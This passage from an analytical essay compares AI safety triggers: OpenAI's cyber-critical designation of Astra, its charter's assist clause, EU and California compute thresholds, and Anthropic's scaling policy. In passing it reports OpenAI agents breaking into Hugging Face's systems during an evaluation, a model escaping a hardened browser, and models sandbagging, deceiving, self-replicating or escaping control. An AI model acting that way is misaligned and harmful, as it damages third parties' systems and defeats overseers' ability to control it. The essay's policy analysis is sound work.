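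On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company then restricted the model's network access, increased protection for its weights and began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter security rules.

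OpenAI made the designation 25 days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

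A trader who had bet on "no" could have disputed the ruling. OpenAI's explanation of the designation closely follows the first condition, but that condition requires "many" critical systems, and the expert trials OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. This shortfall is a poor reason to delay a safety trigger. A model that succeeds against two well-defended systems can probably succeed against others, and waiting to confirm "many" would have left the model under weaker protection for longer.

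Most of the internal precautions began at the "cannot rule out" stage, so the formal designation changed less than it would have if OpenAI had waited for certainty. The designation confirmed that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities first, and then extend access to more people doing defensive work.

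It is hard to tell how much effect the trigger had by itself. That summer, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Without the break-in, a "cannot rule out" finding might have led to a shorter delay, or none.

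OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards met the standard of "sufficiently minimiz[ing]" the risk of severe harm. It decided that they did and released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced. The overview reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other layers of defence, including classifiers and account monitoring. But an outsider can't tell from these figures how much remaining risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

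OpenAI's incentives were mixed. The designation delayed a product and invited scrutiny, but it also showed customers that Astra was better at cybersecurity than any model OpenAI had assessed before. A threshold that made a model look unsafe without also making it look capable would be a harder test of whether a company is willing to make a decision against its own interests.

### A promise worded as a forecast

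OpenAI's charter has an older and more drastic trigger. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the charter gives a typical condition of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This condition is a probability, and the charter doesn't say who should estimate it. OpenAI would have to judge a rival's chances without seeing its unreleased models. Even if OpenAI accepted a competitor's public forecast, the answer could depend on the month in which it checked, because Demis Hassabis's date for AGI, 2028 or 2029, is close to the two-year limit.

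The condition may also fail in the situation OpenAI wrote it for, a race that leaves too little time for safety. If "success" means building AGI first, four evenly matched developers would have at most a 25% chance each, even if it was certain that one of them would succeed within two years. No project would reach 50%, and everyone would keep racing. If "success" means building AGI at all, several projects could exceed 50% at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help. OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival was safety-conscious, so it could decline to help on that ground.

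In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described how OpenAI now intends to work but didn't mention the promise, an omission that Euronews (2026) reported. He wrote that OpenAI might need to work with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he gave no trigger for this and didn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. He also promised transparency about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but didn't say whether the old promise still holds.

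A prediction market could supply the missing forecaster. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that voters should choose goals and let betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. But using a market as a trigger creates a problem, because the forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 70% chance of arriving within a year if a company continues its work and a 20% chance if it pauses, and the company must pause whenever the market price reaches 50%. At a price of 70%, traders expect a pause, so the price should fall to 20%, but at that price the company won't pause, so it should rise to 70% again.

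The usual solution is to ask how likely the capability is if the company does not pause, and to refund all bets if it does. The price can then stay at 70% and trigger the pause, but traders who were right make no profit, which weakens their reason to trade. The company could also bet against the capability to keep the price down. Trading volume on Polymarket's 2025 question about an AGI announcement by OpenAI was only $358,000, a small sum for a developer trying to protect a launch.

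### Compute and revenue in law

Legislators have mostly avoided defining capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The model's developer must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

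A common estimate for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion such values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well below California's.

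A threshold based on training compute has practical advantages over a test of ability. Developers have to plan their computing budgets before training begins, so they know in advance which rules will apply. The total doesn't depend on the harness, the prompt or the number of attempts, and a model can't lower it by underperforming. Regulators can compare it with purchases of chips and electricity. Revenue is even easier to measure because companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold spares universities and small start-ups from paperwork designed for the largest developers.

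But neither threshold measures what a model can do. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.8 a year, as in Anthropic's 2025 calculation, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations could be matched three years later by one that needed about 4.6 × 10²³, far below the European threshold. If the computing used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, it would increase 74-fold over the same three years, so models well behind the frontier could exceed the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore produces more false negatives and more false positives as it ages.

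Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers. The extra samples that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI, for example, would not have added to its training total. Revenue thresholds have a different gap, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could build the most capable model in the world and still avoid the duties that California imposes only on large developers.

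Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which used computing power and training cost to define the models it covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The new law mainly requires disclosure, so a misplaced threshold does less harm.

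Both laws provide for revising their thresholds as they become outdated. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and the act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk. In California, a state department will recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

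Compute therefore works better as a filter than as a definition of dangerous AI. California's SB 53 uses a rough compute threshold to help determine which developers must write more careful capability thresholds of their own. Large developers must publish these thresholds and follow the framework that contains them, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic handles these requirements in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the voluntary policy is not necessarily a breach of the law.

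### The same parts as a bet

| Trigger | Event | Evidence | Adjudicator | Deadline | Amendment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | AI could replace its researchers, or progress doubles because of AI | Tests, staff judgment and measured or expected progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None; risk reports every three to six months | Board approves, after consulting the trust |
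| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Either of two hacking abilities | Benchmarks and expert trials | OpenAI | Safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI revises its own framework |
| OpenAI, charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | A forecast over two years | Not named | None | None in the charter |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The developer's records | European Commission | Developer notifies within two weeks | Commission can change the number |
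| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Computing records and accounts | State authorities and courts | Some duties apply at release, others periodically | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |

In the three company triggers, the company that would bear the burden also decides whether the event has happened, or would have to by default. Caplan had a similar conflict of interest when he graded the exams in his own bet, but Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok. Anthropic's closest equivalent to that appeal is its trust, which since April 2026 has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't overturn Anthropic's ruling. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra, but it didn't give them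 a vote on the designation.

### Precise triggers or discretion

An if-then commitment is useful because people who disagree about the future can accept it, but it only postpones the argument if they later disagree about whether the "if" has happened. For example, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) proposes a treaty that would leave government AI safety institutes to decide when AI is too close to escaping human control. A commenter objected that a proposal can't be called a solution if it leaves the crucial detail for someone else to work out.

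Vague triggers also let standards drift. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as requiring developers to pause if AI shows what looks like deception or pretends to share its developers' goals. The post argues that AI has now done or nearly done these things, and that companies should pause as if they had made the promise. An obvious objection is that its author chose the conditions after seeing which ones had come true. "What looks like" deception is also a very low bar, which one odd laboratory result could meet. Still, people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a trigger written down earlier at least makes the change visible.

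Anthropic's record is the best argument for discretion. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later, the company decided that the level of ability it had specified didn't justify those safeguards. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise needless alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. ARC-AGI and SWE-bench Verified had similar problems when people used them to settle questions about AI progress, and a safety policy tied to either benchmark would have had them too.

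The problem is that Anthropic made these judgments about its own obligations. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and argues that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, but until they do, the company itself decides what "flexible" allows.

One compromise is to use precise wording where a mistake would do little harm. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set an early checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it obliged Anthropic to publish an update, start testing for the full research threshold and aim for better security. If the checkpoint came too early, the result was some extra work. Anthropic still thinks that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter obligations may be sensible, but it hasn't added any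 for AI research since version 3.0.

Precise wording also makes small breaches visible. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. This would not have been a breach if the policy had asked only for "regular" evaluations. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.
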